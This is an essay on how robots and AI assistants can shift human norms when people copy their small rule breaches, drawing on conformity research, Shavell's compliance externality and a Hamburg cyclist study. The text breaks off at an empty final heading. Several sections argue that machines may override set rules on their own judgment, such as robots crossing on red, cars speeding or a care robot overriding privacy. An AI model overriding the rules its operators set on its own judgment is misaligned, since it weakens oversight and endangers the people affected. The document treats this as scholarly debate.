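# Robots and AI assistants as unintended norm setters for the people who imitate them

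## How a machine can set a norm without meaning to

People learn how to behave in public largely by watching other people, and they now share streets and workplaces with machines. People can see a delivery robot, a self-driving car or an AI assistant keep or break small rules. If some of them then behave differently, the machine has set a norm, whether or not anyone designed it to. Psychologists, roboticists and ethicists disagree about how strong this influence is and how much it should matter in deciding which rules a machine may bend.

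Four people might be waiting at a red pedestrian light on an empty road when a delivery robot rolls up beside them, halts for a moment and crosses. The robot crosses because it has a delivery to make and its sensors detect no traffic. Nobody at the company that runs it wanted to teach pedestrians anything, but all four people, still waiting at the kerb, have seen it cross.

The scene is close to real practice, and researchers have staged versions of it to test whether people follow. Starship's *Robots and road users* (2022), a public notice from a company that operates such robots, says they generally cross on green at traffic lights, "or when it is deemed safe to do so". Yet the same notice says the company wants its robots to be "positive role models" for crossing roads safely, so at least one company has thought about the example its machines set. Fox 29's *Food delivery robot struck by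 truck while crossing street in Philadelphia* describes a video of an Uber Eats robot that entered a crosswalk against the signal, was hit by a turning truck, and rolled on with a damaged wheel while onlookers cheered.

A small rule deviation is a breach of a minor law, convention or instruction that does little or no direct harm at the time. Crossing an empty street on red is one example, whether it is an offence, as in some countries, or only goes against official advice, as in others. The breach may still lead to harm later if people who saw it copy it at a busier road.

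### Norms and conformity at the kerb

"Norm" can mean two kinds of belief. A descriptive norm is a person's belief about what most people do in a situation, and an injunctive norm is a belief about what others approve or disapprove of. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) treats these as the "is" and the "ought" of social life and traces each to its own motive. People copy what most others do because it is evidence of what works and saves them thought. They do what others approve of to gain praise or avoid blame. The two norms are easy to confuse because people mostly do what others approve of, but they can differ. A woman at the kerb may believe that most people in this town cross when the road is clear, and also that the father next to her, holding his daughter's hand, would think badly of her for doing it.

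Neither belief is the same as the written rule. *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians* (2018), a survey of research on how the two share the road, gives speed limits as an example. Most drivers exceed the legal limit, so the social norm differs from the law.

The robot's crossing does not obviously change either belief. A descriptive norm concerns what people do, and the robot is not a person. For the crossing to shift the woman's estimate, she has to count the robot as a sort of pedestrian or infer something from the people who deployed it, for example that the company must have looked into this, so crossing here is probably normal. She would also have to make an inference to change her belief about the injunctive norm. She might take the crossing as a sign that the city tolerates it, or notice that nobody at the kerb objects.

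A visible breach can even make people less likely to copy it. Cialdini and colleagues hold that a norm guides behaviour mainly when something draws attention to it. They therefore predicted that seeing one person drop litter in an otherwise clean place would make onlookers *less* likely to litter, because the lone piece of rubbish makes them notice how clean the rest is. By the same reasoning, a single robot crossing in front of four people waiting at the kerb could remind them that people here wait. If three of the four were already halfway across, the robot would instead draw attention to the norm of crossing. A simple theory of copying predicts more crossing in both cases.

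Norms are beliefs, while conformity is behaviour influenced by others. Conformity also comes in two forms, which Deutsch and Gerard distinguished in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955). Informational conformity is following others because one takes their behaviour as evidence of what is correct or safe. Normative conformity is following others to fit in, even when one can see they are wrong. Deutsch and Gerard observed that the two usually occur together, but either can occur alone. A person can say what the group wants to hear without believing it, or accept an opponent's word as evidence without wanting to please them.

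In an example of informational conformity at the kerb, a man who cannot see past a parked van watches the robot go, infers that nothing is coming, and steps off. His inference has some basis, since Starship says its robots' sensors detect moving objects up to 90 metres away. But the robot's movement is much better evidence about traffic than about whether crossing on red is acceptable, and a person can easily treat it as evidence of both. Deutsch and Gerard also expected people to rely on others more when they were unsure of their own judgment. If so, the robot should influence people most where the view is poor, which is also where copying it is most dangerous, because robots and walking adults cross at different speeds and a gap that is long enough for one may be too short for the other.

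Normative conformity depends on caring what someone else thinks. Suppose two of the four follow the robot. The last man can see the red light and thinks one ought to wait, but he feels silly standing there and crosses too. It is harder to imagine him crossing to avoid disappointing the robot. *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers* (Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti, 2021) argues that influence between humans depends partly on social obligation, while a robot that gives no overt social signals influences people only through its perceived competence. Even if this is right, the robot can indirectly affect people who don't trust its sensors. One person can follow it for informational reasons and then influence the next through ordinary social pressure. The spread of a behaviour from the machine to observers, and from them to others, is called propagation.

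### Watching, words and changed conditions

So far the four people have only watched. A machine can also influence them by what it tells or asks them, and by how its presence changes their situation.

Watching is the route to imitation in the strict sense, which is doing something because one saw another do it. Pedestrians already take such cues from each other. *Invisible walls* (2026), a study of how walkers move around other people's conversations, notes that the behaviour of other pedestrians influences both jaywalking and trespassing. Whether pedestrians would take the same cues from a machine is still an open question.

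A robot can also influence norms through what it says, without giving people an act to imitate. MotorBiscuit's *Washington man unloads on delivery robot when it asked for help* reports on a robot that asked a passer-by, "Push crosswalk button for me?" A person who presses the button is complying with a request rather than copying the robot. In this case the request supports the rule, since the button brings the green light. But a robot's words can also weaken a norm without any programmer intending it. Jackson and Williams's *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots* describes a robot that is told to "break her phone" after two women with phones have been mentioned. Typical dialogue software asks a clarifying question as soon as it detects an ambiguity, before any module for moral reasoning has run, so the robot asks whether it should break Shauna's phone or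 Leah's. It might never break either, but the question implies that it is willing to. A listener may come away thinking the act more acceptable than before, which would be a change in the listener's injunctive norm.

The remaining route is behavioural adaptation, in which people change their conduct because a machine changes the risks or payoffs, without copying the machine. Starship tells drivers that they need not wait for a robot at a zebra crossing, and its robots hold back or reverse when they detect a vehicle. A driver who passes a waiting robot every morning may get used to not slowing down there. He would be responding to the robot's cautious driving rather than imitating it. Adaptation can follow from a machine's keeping to the rules as well as from its lapses, which is one reason to distinguish it from imitation.

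It makes sense to study the three together, partly because they are hard to tell apart from outside. Jackson and Williams imagine a road on which every automated car keeps the same following distance, and suggest that human drivers might come to do the same or change their driving in some other way. If the humans do match the distance, they may be copying the cars, or they may have found that any other gap no longer works in that traffic. An observer would see the same thing in both cases. Studying the three together is also useful in practice, because anyone deciding how a robot should behave at a red light will want to know about all the rule-breaking that follows from the choice, by whatever route. But the remedies differ. Making the robot wait for green removes a bad example, but it does nothing about drivers who have learned that the robot always gives way.

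*Bad machines corrupt good morals*, a review by Köbis, Bonnefon and Rahwan of how AI might lead people into unethical behaviour, makes a related division into four roles a machine can play: role model, advisor, partner and delegate. The role model corresponds to watching and the advisor to words. Partners and delegates are a separate matter, because a person does wrong together with the machine or hands the wrongdoing over to it. Köbis and colleagues worried more about partners and delegates, and judged that machines acting as role models or advisors might not yet corrupt people more than other humans do. That judgment is several years old, and it concerns serious ethical breaches more than minor ones such as ignoring a red light.

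Jackson and Williams also distinguish self-driving cars, whose normative influence they call "passive, incidental, and unintentional", from robots that talk, which they think can shape norms actively and purposefully. The clarifying question about the phones complicates this distinction, since a talking robot can evidently weaken a norm by accident too.

### Whether people treat the machine as one of themselves

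The watching route depends on how the people at the kerb regard the robot. In the best-known account, *The Media Equation*, Reeves and Nass (1996) argue that people respond to computers, television and other media as they respond to real people and places. As applied to computers and their successors, this idea is known as the "computers as social actors" (CASA) hypothesis. Its central claim is that people apply social rules to machines automatically. For example, people are polite to someone who asks what they think of him, and Reeves and Nass maintain that people are also polite to a computer that asks about its own performance.

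Reeves and Nass argue that people respond socially to machines without mistaking them for humans, and even while believing it is unreasonable to do so. Experts respond this way as much as children. Reeves and Nass describe a congressional hearing on television violence at which the entertainer Shari Lewis appeared with her hand puppet, Lamb Chop. The puppet made a statement, and a senator asked Lewis whether she agreed with it. Their explanation is evolutionary. For nearly all of the 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed, anything that behaved socially was a person, so the brain never needed a way to tell real social partners from apparent ones. People can override the response by thinking about it, but that takes effort, and they tend to fail when they are tired or distracted, as many people waiting at a red light in the evening are.

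*Building a Stronger CASA* (Gambino, Fox and Ratan, 2020) sets out two conditions for the hypothesis, both from the original research programme: the machine must give off enough social cues, and people must see it as a source of communication, not just a channel for someone else's. A stapler with googly eyes does not meet them. A silent box on wheels might not either, although the robot in Philadelphia flashed heart-shaped eyes after the collision and a bystander called it "my friend". The paper also proposes amending the hypothesis, because after decades of living with computers people may have developed separate scripts for dealing with machines, and may follow those just as unthinkingly. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) goes further and suggests that the original effect may hold only while a technology is new.

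If people apply social rules to machines, as CASA proposes, and one of those rules is to treat what others do as a guide to what is normal, then seeing the robot cross should influence people at the kerb much as seeing a stranger cross would. People may plausibly extend this rule to machines, but they could easily be polite to a machine without taking its behaviour as a guide.

The rival expectation rests on the idea that people put robots in a category of their own. *The new ontological category hypothesis in human-robot interaction* (2011) proposes that robots with a personality may be a new basic kind of being. Severson and Carlson (2010) raise the same possibility for children, and ask whether children who attribute feelings to a robot mean it or are pretending. Weisman (2022), in *Extraordinary entities*, accepts that robots are hard to classify as either animate or inanimate, since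 people readily credit them with memory and goals but not with life. But she doubts that this makes them exceptional, because plants, germs and spirits have always been hard to classify too.

People who sort robots separately from humans might still learn from them how *humans* ought to behave. Ruling this out takes a further premise, that people carry norms over only within a category, much as nobody concludes from a pigeon walking across the road that pedestrians may do the same. Even if that premise holds, it doesn't rule out informational conformity. The man behind the parked van can regard the robot as utterly alien and still take its movement as a sign that the road is clear. Jackson and Williams accept that people see robots as different in kind from humans where moral agency is concerned, but still believe that robots can shape human norms.

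### The question in dispute

The robot's crossing did next to no harm by itself. If it did any, most of it probably lies in what the onlookers go on to do. Some writers call this kind of effect a compliance externality, meaning the effect that seeing one party keep or break a rule has on whether observers keep it. The dispute is over whether to judge a machine's small deviations from rules by how much people copy them.

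One answer is that a robot's crossing can be harmless in itself but still wrong once the behaviour of everyone who copies it is counted. Another is that each deviation should be judged on its own merits, and that people who copy a robot across the road are responsible for their own choice. The third is that a machine should follow the ordinary rules by default and depart from them only for a strong reason, without anyone having to estimate each time how many people are likely to follow.

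## The case for counting the people who copy

The argument for judging a robot's crossing partly by the people who copy it comes from legal scholars. They developed it for human lawbreakers, but most of it also applies to machines.

### Obeying the law for other people's sake

In *When Is Compliance with the Law Socially Desirable?*, Shavell (2012) models a person who has some wish to do good for society and asks when obeying the law would achieve it. This is hard for her to judge because she knows less than the lawmakers about some of what matters and more about the rest. At a pedestrian light, for instance, the officials who put up the signal may know how many pedestrians have been hit there and how fast drivers take the bend. A woman waiting to cross knows neither, but she can see that no car is coming, which the officials could not have known in advance.

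The rule therefore reflects information she lacks, which is a reason to obey it even when waiting looks pointless. But she can also see things the rule leaves out, and that is a reason to trust her own judgment. If she were alone, she would only have to decide whether the rule or her judgment was the better guide this time.

Other people at the kerb give the pedestrian something else to consider, because they may copy her. *When Is It Socially Desirable For An Individual To Comply With The Law?* (Shavell, 2010), an earlier working version of the article, calls this effect the compliance externality. In economics, an externality is an effect of someone's decision on people who had no part in making it. Even if she is right that the road is clear and that waiting wastes a minute, she could do more good by waiting if her crossing would lead enough of the onlookers to cross at the wrong moment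 somewhere else.

The onlookers see what she does, but they don't learn what she knows. In *Why You Should Be A Law-Abiding Anarchist (Except When You Shouldn't)* (2005), the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd bases her own version of the argument on this gap. She thinks breaking a rule matters no more in itself than breaking a stick. Yet she accepts that a justified breach can lead other people into unjustified ones, and she counts this as a good reason to keep the rule. Her example is parents who jaywalk when they are alone but use the crossing when their children are with them, because the children can't tell when jaywalking is safe. She adds that adults sometimes need the same protection.

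So a person can accept the argument without believing that the law deserves obedience for its own sake. Hurd's objection to a breach is that people who see it will copy it where they shouldn't. If the four people at the kerb went on to cross only roads as empty as this one, she would have no objection. Applying the argument therefore requires knowing how many observers change their behaviour and how often the change is a mistake.

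### Cyclists at a red light in Hamburg

Shavell's model concerns what a well-meaning person would take into account. Fabbri and Hoeppner (2018), in *Compliance Externalities And The Role Model Effect on Law Abidance*, investigated whether real people take it into account. They reasoned that someone who cares about the example he sets will obey more often in front of people who are easily influenced. Children are an obvious example because their behaviour is more malleable than adults' and they may be worse at working out why someone broke a rule.

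In May and June 2015, two data collectors watched cyclists at two junctions in Hamburg where a cycle path crosses a road. They sat on a bench, at a bus stop at one junction and in a school courtyard at the other, and kept the recording sheet inside an open book. They wanted cases in which traffic posed no danger to the rider and the signal was clear. They therefore counted only riders who came along the cycle path while the bicycle light was red, the light for cars was green, and the road was free of vehicles for at least seven seconds, long enough for even a very timid rider to cross.

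A rider counted as obeying if he stopped and stayed put until his light turned green. Crossing counted as a violation only if his light was still red and the cars' light still green, and the lights had shown that combination for at least three seconds. The collectors recorded only the first rider in each red phase. They discarded phases in which some riders stopped while others crossed, and they paused when a cyclist was on the phone, they heard a siren, or passengers were getting on or off a bus nearby.

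The researchers counted anyone who looked shorter than 120 centimetres as a child. To make this easier to judge from the bench, they stuck a red concert poster to the traffic lights with its lower edge at that height. For six hours on the first day, the two collectors worked side by side but independently. All 83 pairs of their records agreed on whether the rider had obeyed and whether a child was there.

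Fabbri and Hoeppner gathered 445 observations of cyclists at red lights, 79 of them with children present. About 68% of the cyclists rode through the red light when no child was there, compared with about 10%, or roughly eight riders, when one was. Other bystanders lowered the rate by about six percentage points, a gap small enough to be chance. The effect of children was still about 54 points after the researchers adjusted for the hour, the day, the junction, and the rider's sex and apparent age.

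Cyclists might stop near a child because they are afraid the child will dart out, rather than to set an example. To check this, Fabbri and Hoeppner repeated the comparison using only children in strollers, in bicycle seats or in an adult's arms, who could not dart out. About 15% of cyclists ran the light in front of these children, compared with 68% when no child was there. Leaving out children who stood on the cyclist's own side of the road also made little difference.

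Crowded pavements don't seem to explain why riders behave differently when a child is at the lights. When Fabbri and Hoeppner dropped every case with bystanders other than the child and the child's companions, the estimated effect was still 50 points or more. Nobody assigned children to junctions at random, so the riders who met them may have differed from other riders in some way the collectors didn't record, but that difference would have to be very large to explain a gap of this size.

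### Why the riders stopped

Watching cyclists does not reveal their motives, so in March 2016 Fabbri and Hoeppner ran an online experiment with 309 people from German-speaking countries. They recruited participants through social-network groups in which people in a city help each other. Each participant imagined cycling up to a red light with a clear view, no vehicles near and certainly no police. The five versions of the scene, each with a drawing, differed only in who was at the light across the road.

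When nobody else was there, 68% said they would cross, the same share as on the street. The figure fell to 30% with adults looking on, 8% with children and adults who weren't their parents, 4% with children and their parents, and zero with children alone.

The participants who chose to wait then rated six reasons for waiting on a scale from 0 to 100: they feared a fine, a rule is a rule, they didn't want anyone yelling at them, they went along with others who were waiting, they didn't want to be a bad example, and other people might move unpredictably. Only the bad-example rating was clearly higher when the scene included children, by about 13 points.

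This is weaker evidence than the street data. The bad-example item also included the words "I am concerned about how my fellow men perceive me", so it mixed a wish to teach with a wish to look good. When a referee pointed this out, Fabbri and Hoeppner replied that everyone rated the same item and that their analysis depends on how the rating changes between scenes. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because people may care more about looking bad when children are watching.

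The findings on adult onlookers are also unclear. Fabbri and Hoeppner write that adult onlookers, if anything, lowered the bad-example rating, but their table shows a rise of almost 12 points. That is nearly as large as the rise for children, though with only 60 people in the comparison it could easily be noise. Participants also said that adult onlookers would restrain them far more than adults restrained anyone in Hamburg. Fabbri and Hoeppner concede that some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

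The street result doesn't depend on the questionnaire. The riders who stopped gave up time on a clear road, and the threat of a fine was the same whether or not a child was there. People already judge their own small deviations partly by who is watching. Asking designers to judge a robot's deviations the same way would extend this everyday habit to them without requiring a new moral standard.

It is less clear that riders who stop at red lights in front of children do so because they expect to be copied. A toddler in a bicycle seat won't cross roads alone for years, so a rider who stops in front of her is either thinking years ahead or following a convention against running red lights in front of children. Fabbri and Hoeppner describe educating children by example as a shared value in the society they studied. An injunctive norm of that kind would produce the same figures even if no rider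 thought about what the child might do later. The convention may exist because children do copy, but nobody followed these children to see how they crossed afterwards, so the riders could be wrong about their influence.

The riders' behaviour also does little to support counting adults. They ran the light almost as often in front of other bystanders as when nobody was around, either because they thought adults wouldn't copy them or because they thought adults were responsible for their own choices. A robot company that followed these cyclists' example would hold its robots back near a school but let them cross in front of the four people at the kerb. Hurd would want it to consider those four as well. The study covers a trivial offence at two junctions in one German city, and Fabbri and Hoeppner think it plausible that the effect disappears for serious crimes.

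### From one cyclist to a fleet

A delivery company's software decides what its robots will do at every crossing, whereas a cyclist decides about one crossing at a time. Suppose a company runs 500 robots in a city, and each robot reaches ten red lights a day where the road is clear and two people are waiting. If the software lets the robots cross, people will see a robot run a red light 10,000 times a day. Similarly, an AI assistant that tells users not to bother with some minor rule can give the same answer in millions of conversations.

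A fleet multiplies the minutes saved as well as the bad examples, so scale alone doesn't make the argument stronger for machines. If the time saved by one crossing outweighs its small bad effect on observers, the same is true of 10,000 crossings, provided that each sighting does the same harm as the first. The argument is stronger for machines only if repeated sightings do more harm together than they would separately.

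A company whose robots set an example thousands of times a day can expect to influence somebody, if people copy robots at all. It therefore lacks the excuse of a single cyclist, who can say that his example almost certainly made no difference to anyone and will usually be right. The company could also test whether people copy its robots by letting them cross in one district, making them wait in another, and counting what pedestrians do in each.

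Seeing the same behavior repeatedly may also change what people think is normal. A commuter who sees a stranger cross on red learns very little about local custom, because some strangers cross and others wait. If she sees robots cross every morning for a year and never sees one wait, crossing may begin to seem normal. Robots running the same software set a more uniform example than a crowd of pedestrians does. Where people wait mainly because others do, each person who stops waiting gives the next person less reason to wait, so a small influence could in principle shift a town from mostly waiting to mostly crossing.

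A careful observer would resist some of this influence, because a thousand robots with the same software represent one company's decision, and seeing it repeated is no further evidence that it was right. But people at a kerb have little reason to think about software, and they may respond to the number of robots they see.

A further reason is that a robot may have information that onlookers lack. A cyclist and the people watching him have roughly the same eyesight, so if he can see that the road is clear, they generally can too. But a robot may detect a car well before a pedestrian could. In Shavell's model, the robot has better private information than a human would, so it will more often be justified in ignoring the signal. The onlookers don't have that information, and they are the people Hurd worries about, who are less able to tell when the rule is wrong. Better sensors would make crossing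 safer for the robot but not for the people who copy it.

However, a company can stop a robot or AI assistant from setting a bad example overnight by updating its software, whereas nobody can change the behavior of Hamburg's cyclists that way. People might still keep the habits they had picked up before the update.

The more serious doubt is whether people copy machines at all, since they may not see a robot as one of their own. Pedestrians who see an ambulance go through a red light don't conclude that they may do so too, because they understand that ambulances work under different rules. The argument from scale depends on each sighting having some effect. If people think of delivery robots as they do ambulances, that effect might be close to zero, and 10,000 sightings a day could change nothing. The Hamburg study doesn't resolve this doubt, because it concerns what humans do in front of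 human children.

### Deviations worth copying

If a robot's effects on observers count, the good ones count too, so this argument doesn't favour obedience as such. A robot might break local rules by moving off the pavement onto the edge of the road to let a woman in a wheelchair pass. If the people behind it start making room for her as well, their copying counts further in favour of what the robot did.

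Rule-keeping needs the same scrutiny. A robot that waits at a red light may do good by holding back a boy who would have misjudged the gap. It may also do a small harm by keeping an adult waiting a needless minute at an empty road. Cialdini and colleagues' prediction about litter also implies that one robot crossing alone on red might remind everyone else that people here wait. On this view, that reminder would count in favour of the crossing.

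For a delivery robot, the company that earns money from faster deliveries would probably make these estimates. *Legal Design for the "Good Man"* (Stone, 2016) describes two law-abiding characters who handle such estimates differently. Jane obeys a law only when she believes breaking it would have bad enough consequences for society, so she has to work out the consequences each time. Polly cares about the same consequences but obeys as a standing policy, because she expects to make mistakes if she weighs them case by case.

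A company that counted the people who copy its robots would be reasoning like Jane. Unlike Jane at the kerb, it could do the calculation once, in an office, with data. But Stone also notes that people can go wrong by evaluating their options in a self-serving way, and more time and data would not prevent that, because the company would still be hoping to find that its robots lead few people astray.

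## The case for judging each deviation on its own merits

A company could judge each case of a robot breaking a rule without considering whether people will copy it, so it wouldn't need to estimate how many do. It would consider only why the robot broke the rule and how that affected the people directly involved. If a robot has a good enough reason to cross an empty road on red, the crossing is justified however many people are waiting at the kerb.

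The best argument for this view starts from the fact that people write rules in advance and can't foresee every case. *Accounting for Context* (2026), a paper on how machines might weigh rival moral theories, gives the example of a park that bans vehicles because they endanger people on foot. The ban would also keep out an ambulance, so the driver should ignore it. It would be odd for her to stop first and estimate how many motorists might see her and copy her by taking a short cut through the park.

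But the example doesn't show that those motorists are irrelevant. The driver would make the same decision if she counted them, because a patient's life outweighs any plausible number of short cuts. Counting imitators changes the decision only when breaking the rule does little good or when many people are likely to copy it. Small deviations often do little good, so the disagreement matters in those cases.

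### Breaking a rule for someone else's good

Employees sometimes break a rule to help a customer, a patient or a colleague. Researchers call this pro-social rule breaking, and Ramanayake, Wicke and Nallur (2021), in *Immune Moral Models?*, argue that machines should be able to do it too. Following Morrison, who studied the behaviour in workplaces, they define it as intentionally breaking a rule to promote the welfare of one or more of the people affected. This excludes a nurse who forgets a protocol and a clerk who skips a form to get home early. In Morrison's study, 60% of the rule-breaking that people reported had a pro-social motive.

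Ramanayake and colleagues point to emergency medicine, where most staff are willing to depart from procedure for a patient's benefit, especially when the rules don't fit the patient's immediate needs. They also imagine a robot that cares for an elderly man and has to respect his privacy, but can't tell whether he is asleep or unconscious. They think the robot should break the privacy rule if that would do more good.

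Programmers could write the exception in advance, for instance by letting the robot ignore the privacy rule once the man has been still for ten minutes. Ramanayake and colleagues doubt this would be enough, because a list of exceptions is a longer set of rules and will miss cases too. They want the machine to learn when it should override a rule. They add that repeated attempts to override the same rule are a sign to its designers that the rule needs changing.

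To find out when people think a rule should be set aside, researchers asked 156 people to imagine volunteering at a Covid-19 vaccination centre. The government had published a schedule that put high-risk groups first. The volunteer could break it by giving some doses to local celebrities, who would then persuade sceptical people to get vaccinated. Each participant read one of three versions, in which the people who would lose their appointments faced a high, medium or low risk from waiting two more weeks.

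Participants were willing to move fewer appointments as the risk rose, on average up to 50% in the low-risk version, 35% in the medium and 22% in the high. The minimum share of the community they wanted the celebrities to persuade averaged at least 33% in each version and didn't differ clearly between them. Ramanayake and colleagues conclude that a machine should break a rule only when the harm is low and the expected benefit to others is significantly high, and that it should try harder to find such benefits when breaking the rule would do little harm.

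The experiment only weakly supports that conclusion. The form accepted only numbers from 1 to 100, so nobody could answer that they would move no appointments. People's views on what they would accept in an imagined clinic also don't settle what a machine ought to do. The conclusion is still sensible, and stricter than it may look. Ramanayake and colleagues say a self-driving car shouldn't cross a double white line just because its passenger will be late for work. By that standard, a robot shouldn't cross on red to deliver dinner a minute sooner, even if nobody is there to see it.

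The vaccine case also shows how hard it is to judge a deviation without considering imitation. All the good in it comes from people following a celebrity's example. Anyone who counts that in favour of breaking the schedule needs a reason not to count the harm from bad examples against breaking other rules.

But some pro-social rule breaking has no audience, and it can be judged only by its direct effects and the reasons for it. In *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) simulated a robot that reminds an elderly resident to take her medicine. She acknowledges the reminder, but the robot detects that she hasn't taken the dose. One of its rules requires it to report this to a care worker, which could protect her health but would override her wishes. It could instead log the missed dose or remind her again. The robot normally follows its rules and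 may break one only if similar cases judged by an experienced carer support doing so and the action fits the weights its designers have set for her autonomy, her wellbeing and risk.

### Speeding and mounting the pavement

Somebody is nearly always watching how a vehicle behaves on the road. Reed, Leiman and colleagues (2021) argue in *Ethics of automated vehicles* that self-driving vehicles should sometimes break traffic rules because strict obedience isn't always safest. They examine two cases, exceeding the speed limit and mounting the pavement, drawing on responses to a consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales.

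Some respondents could imagine a car needing to speed briefly to finish overtaking before it met oncoming traffic. Others thought it safer for a car to slow gradually when the limit drops than to brake sharply. They would let the car exceed the limit for at most five or ten seconds, by an amount that depended on the place, and never just because a passenger asked. Opponents replied that a car that has to speed to finish overtaking shouldn't have begun to overtake. They also feared that any tolerance would become the real speed limit. That could happen even if no driver copied a car, if manufacturers set their cars to the higher speed.

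Respondents' support for letting the car mount the pavement depended on the reason. A majority would allow it as a last resort to avoid a collision, and a small majority would allow it at low speed to let an emergency vehicle pass. Only about a third would allow it to keep traffic moving. The proposals assumed that leaving the road was less risky than staying on it, that a human driver would be justified in doing the same, and that the car could detect kerbs and pedestrians reliably. The car would move at parking speed, and a person would steer it back onto the road. Reed and colleagues warn that these assumptions may not hold.

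Reed and colleagues don't think anyone could list every such case in advance. They propose what they call an ethical goal function, a mathematical statement of which outcomes and behaviour count as good or bad, and by how much. The car would use it to score its options, obeying the limit or exceeding it, and choose the one that scores highest. They want governments to set the function after public consultation. Otherwise manufacturers would decide for themselves, or passengers might choose a setting that favours their own safety over a pedestrian's.

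Reed and colleagues list factors that might go into choosing a speed: collision risk, the road, the vehicle, the weather, and the presence and behaviour of other road users. They don't list what the driver behind might learn from watching, but a government could add it. If human drivers copied speeding robotaxis and crashed, those crashes would matter to road safety like any others. So Reed and colleagues' argument for breaking some traffic rules gives no reason to ignore imitators.

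### The copier's own choice

One reason to ignore imitators when judging a robot's deviation would be that they make their own choices. Suppose a robot crosses on a red light, the last man at the kerb follows it, and a cyclist swerves to avoid him and falls. The man saw the red light, and nobody made him cross. Holding the robot's owner responsible for the fall seems to treat the man as if he couldn't think for himself.

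Anglo-American criminal law has a version of this idea called the autonomy doctrine. *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* (Blomberg, 2023) quotes the legal scholar Glanville Williams's statement of it. Someone who starts a dangerous course of events is often responsible for what follows. But a later person becomes responsible instead if he is old enough, of sound mind, fully aware of what he is doing, and not acting under pressure the first person created.

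The doctrine is easier to accept than to justify. In *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, Bazargan-Forward (2016) quotes the legal scholar Sanford Kadish, who finds the origin of the underlying view "a bit mysterious", and describes the view with the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's phrase "an intuition in search of a foundation".

Blomberg rejects the doctrine as a claim about morality, though he allows that it may be good legal policy. In his main example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He tells Omar, truthfully, that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, and he expects Omar to take revenge. Omar freely chooses to kill Mouzone and does. Blomberg argues that Stringer is as much to blame as if he had fired the gun himself, because he intended the killing and foresaw how it would come about. Omar is fully to blame too, and one person's blame does not reduce the other's. If Blomberg is right,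 the man at the kerb can be fully responsible for following the robot, and the robot's owner is not excused as a result.

However, Stringer wanted the killing, while a delivery company doesn't want anyone to copy its robots. Blomberg's main argument doesn't cover wrongdoing that people bring about recklessly or negligently, though he thinks it plausible that they also bear some, but not full, blame for it.

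Bazargan-Forward's examples are closer. A construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal drives it off and wrecks someone's property. If the vandal escapes, the owners can demand compensation from the worker. Bazargan-Forward also argues that the vandal does the greater wrong, other things being equal, because she makes the worker a party to damage he never wanted, and so wrongs him as well as the owners. This explains why people look first to the person who did the damage while still holding the careless one responsible.

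It applies only partly to copying. The vandal needed the keys, whereas the man at the kerb could have crossed without the robot, which at most gave him the idea or a reason to think crossing was safe. Bazargan-Forward suspects that giving someone the means differs morally from giving them a motive, but leaves the question for later work.

*The responsibility of setting a bad example* (2024) reports five studies with 945 participants, using cases that ranged from cruelty to animals to online bullying. Participants blamed the person who set the example for harm done by those who copied it. But people can blame someone unfairly. Cruelty and bullying are also wrong even if nobody copies them, so someone who condemns a bully for inspiring others may not condemn a robot's owner for a crossing that harmed nobody.

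### Foreseeable copying, children and hidden reasons

The first reply to the free-choice objection is that a company with a large fleet can foresee that some people will copy its robots. But foreseeing what others will do isn't enough to make someone responsible for it. A shop that sells bicycles can be sure some customers will ride through red lights, and few people would blame the shop.

In the bulldozer case, the worker was already careless when he left the keys behind, because taking them would have required no effort. The two sides dispute whether the robot's crossing is careless in the same way. To settle this, someone would have to compare the risk from people copying the robot with the downside of making it wait, and that comparison already takes imitators into account.

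Bazargan-Forward also shows how to calculate the risk. Suppose a robot's crossing raises the chance that an onlooker will copy it by one percentage point, and each copied crossing carries a 1% risk of an accident. The robot then adds a risk of one in 10,000 for each onlooker, far below the one in a hundred that the copier takes. This may be part of why the copier seems more responsible. But he points out that the first person's act can be riskier if it could lead to harm through several people. In this example, the robot's added risk would equal a single copier's if a hundred people were watching. The foresight reply is therefore weak for one crossing on a quiet street but stronger for a fleet of robots on busy streets.

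Children are a simpler case, because the autonomy doctrine doesn't apply to them. A six-year-old who follows a robot into the road hasn't reached the age of responsibility, so on Williams's own terms she can't replace anyone as the responsible party. There is also evidence that young children copy before they evaluate. In *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, Schleihauf and Hoehl (2021) found that children at first copied a person's visibly pointless actions whether that person had behaved kindly or badly. They came to prefer the kind person's method only once they knew there was more than one.

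That study used human models and a harmless task, so it doesn't show that a child would follow a robot into traffic. But if she would, a defender of judging each crossing on its merits can accept the reply without giving up much. The defender can count the immediate danger to a child about to step off the kerb behind a robot as a direct effect of the crossing. This leads to the Hamburg cyclists' policy of holding back in front of children but not adults.

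The hardest reply to answer is Hurd's point that onlookers see the act but not the reason for it. Under the autonomy doctrine, responsibility passes only to someone who is fully aware of what he is doing. A similar principle from the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, which Bazargan-Forward quotes, requires that the second person's act be "free, deliberate and informed" and that he intended the harm or recklessly risked it. Because the robot went, the man behind the parked van thinks the road is clear. He intends no harm and may be mistaken rather than reckless, so the principle that was supposed to make him responsible in the company's place doesn't cover him.

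One answer is that an onlooker should recognise that he doesn't know why the robot broke the rule. A sensible adult who sees a car mount the pavement doesn't conclude that driving there is allowed, and a man who can't see past a van should look before he steps out. This is fair when the exception is obvious, as when a robotaxi pulls onto the pavement to let an ambulance through and everyone can hear the siren. It is less fair when the breach looks like ordinary behaviour. A driver who sees a robotaxi exceed the limit for six seconds may not know that it was avoiding a collision, since plenty of drivers already speed for no good reason.

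A better answer is to make the reason visible. Ramanayake and colleagues want machines to be able to explain why they broke a rule, to build trust and help developers find errors. *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a machine should give the user its reasons when it refuses a command. But these explanations go to users and engineers. Someone at the kerb would need a signal readable from across the street, perhaps a light that means the robot is responding to an emergency. Even that would help only if people would recognise the reason as an exception. A light meaning that the robot's sensors detect a clear road might encourage the man behind the van to follow.

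### What always obeying costs

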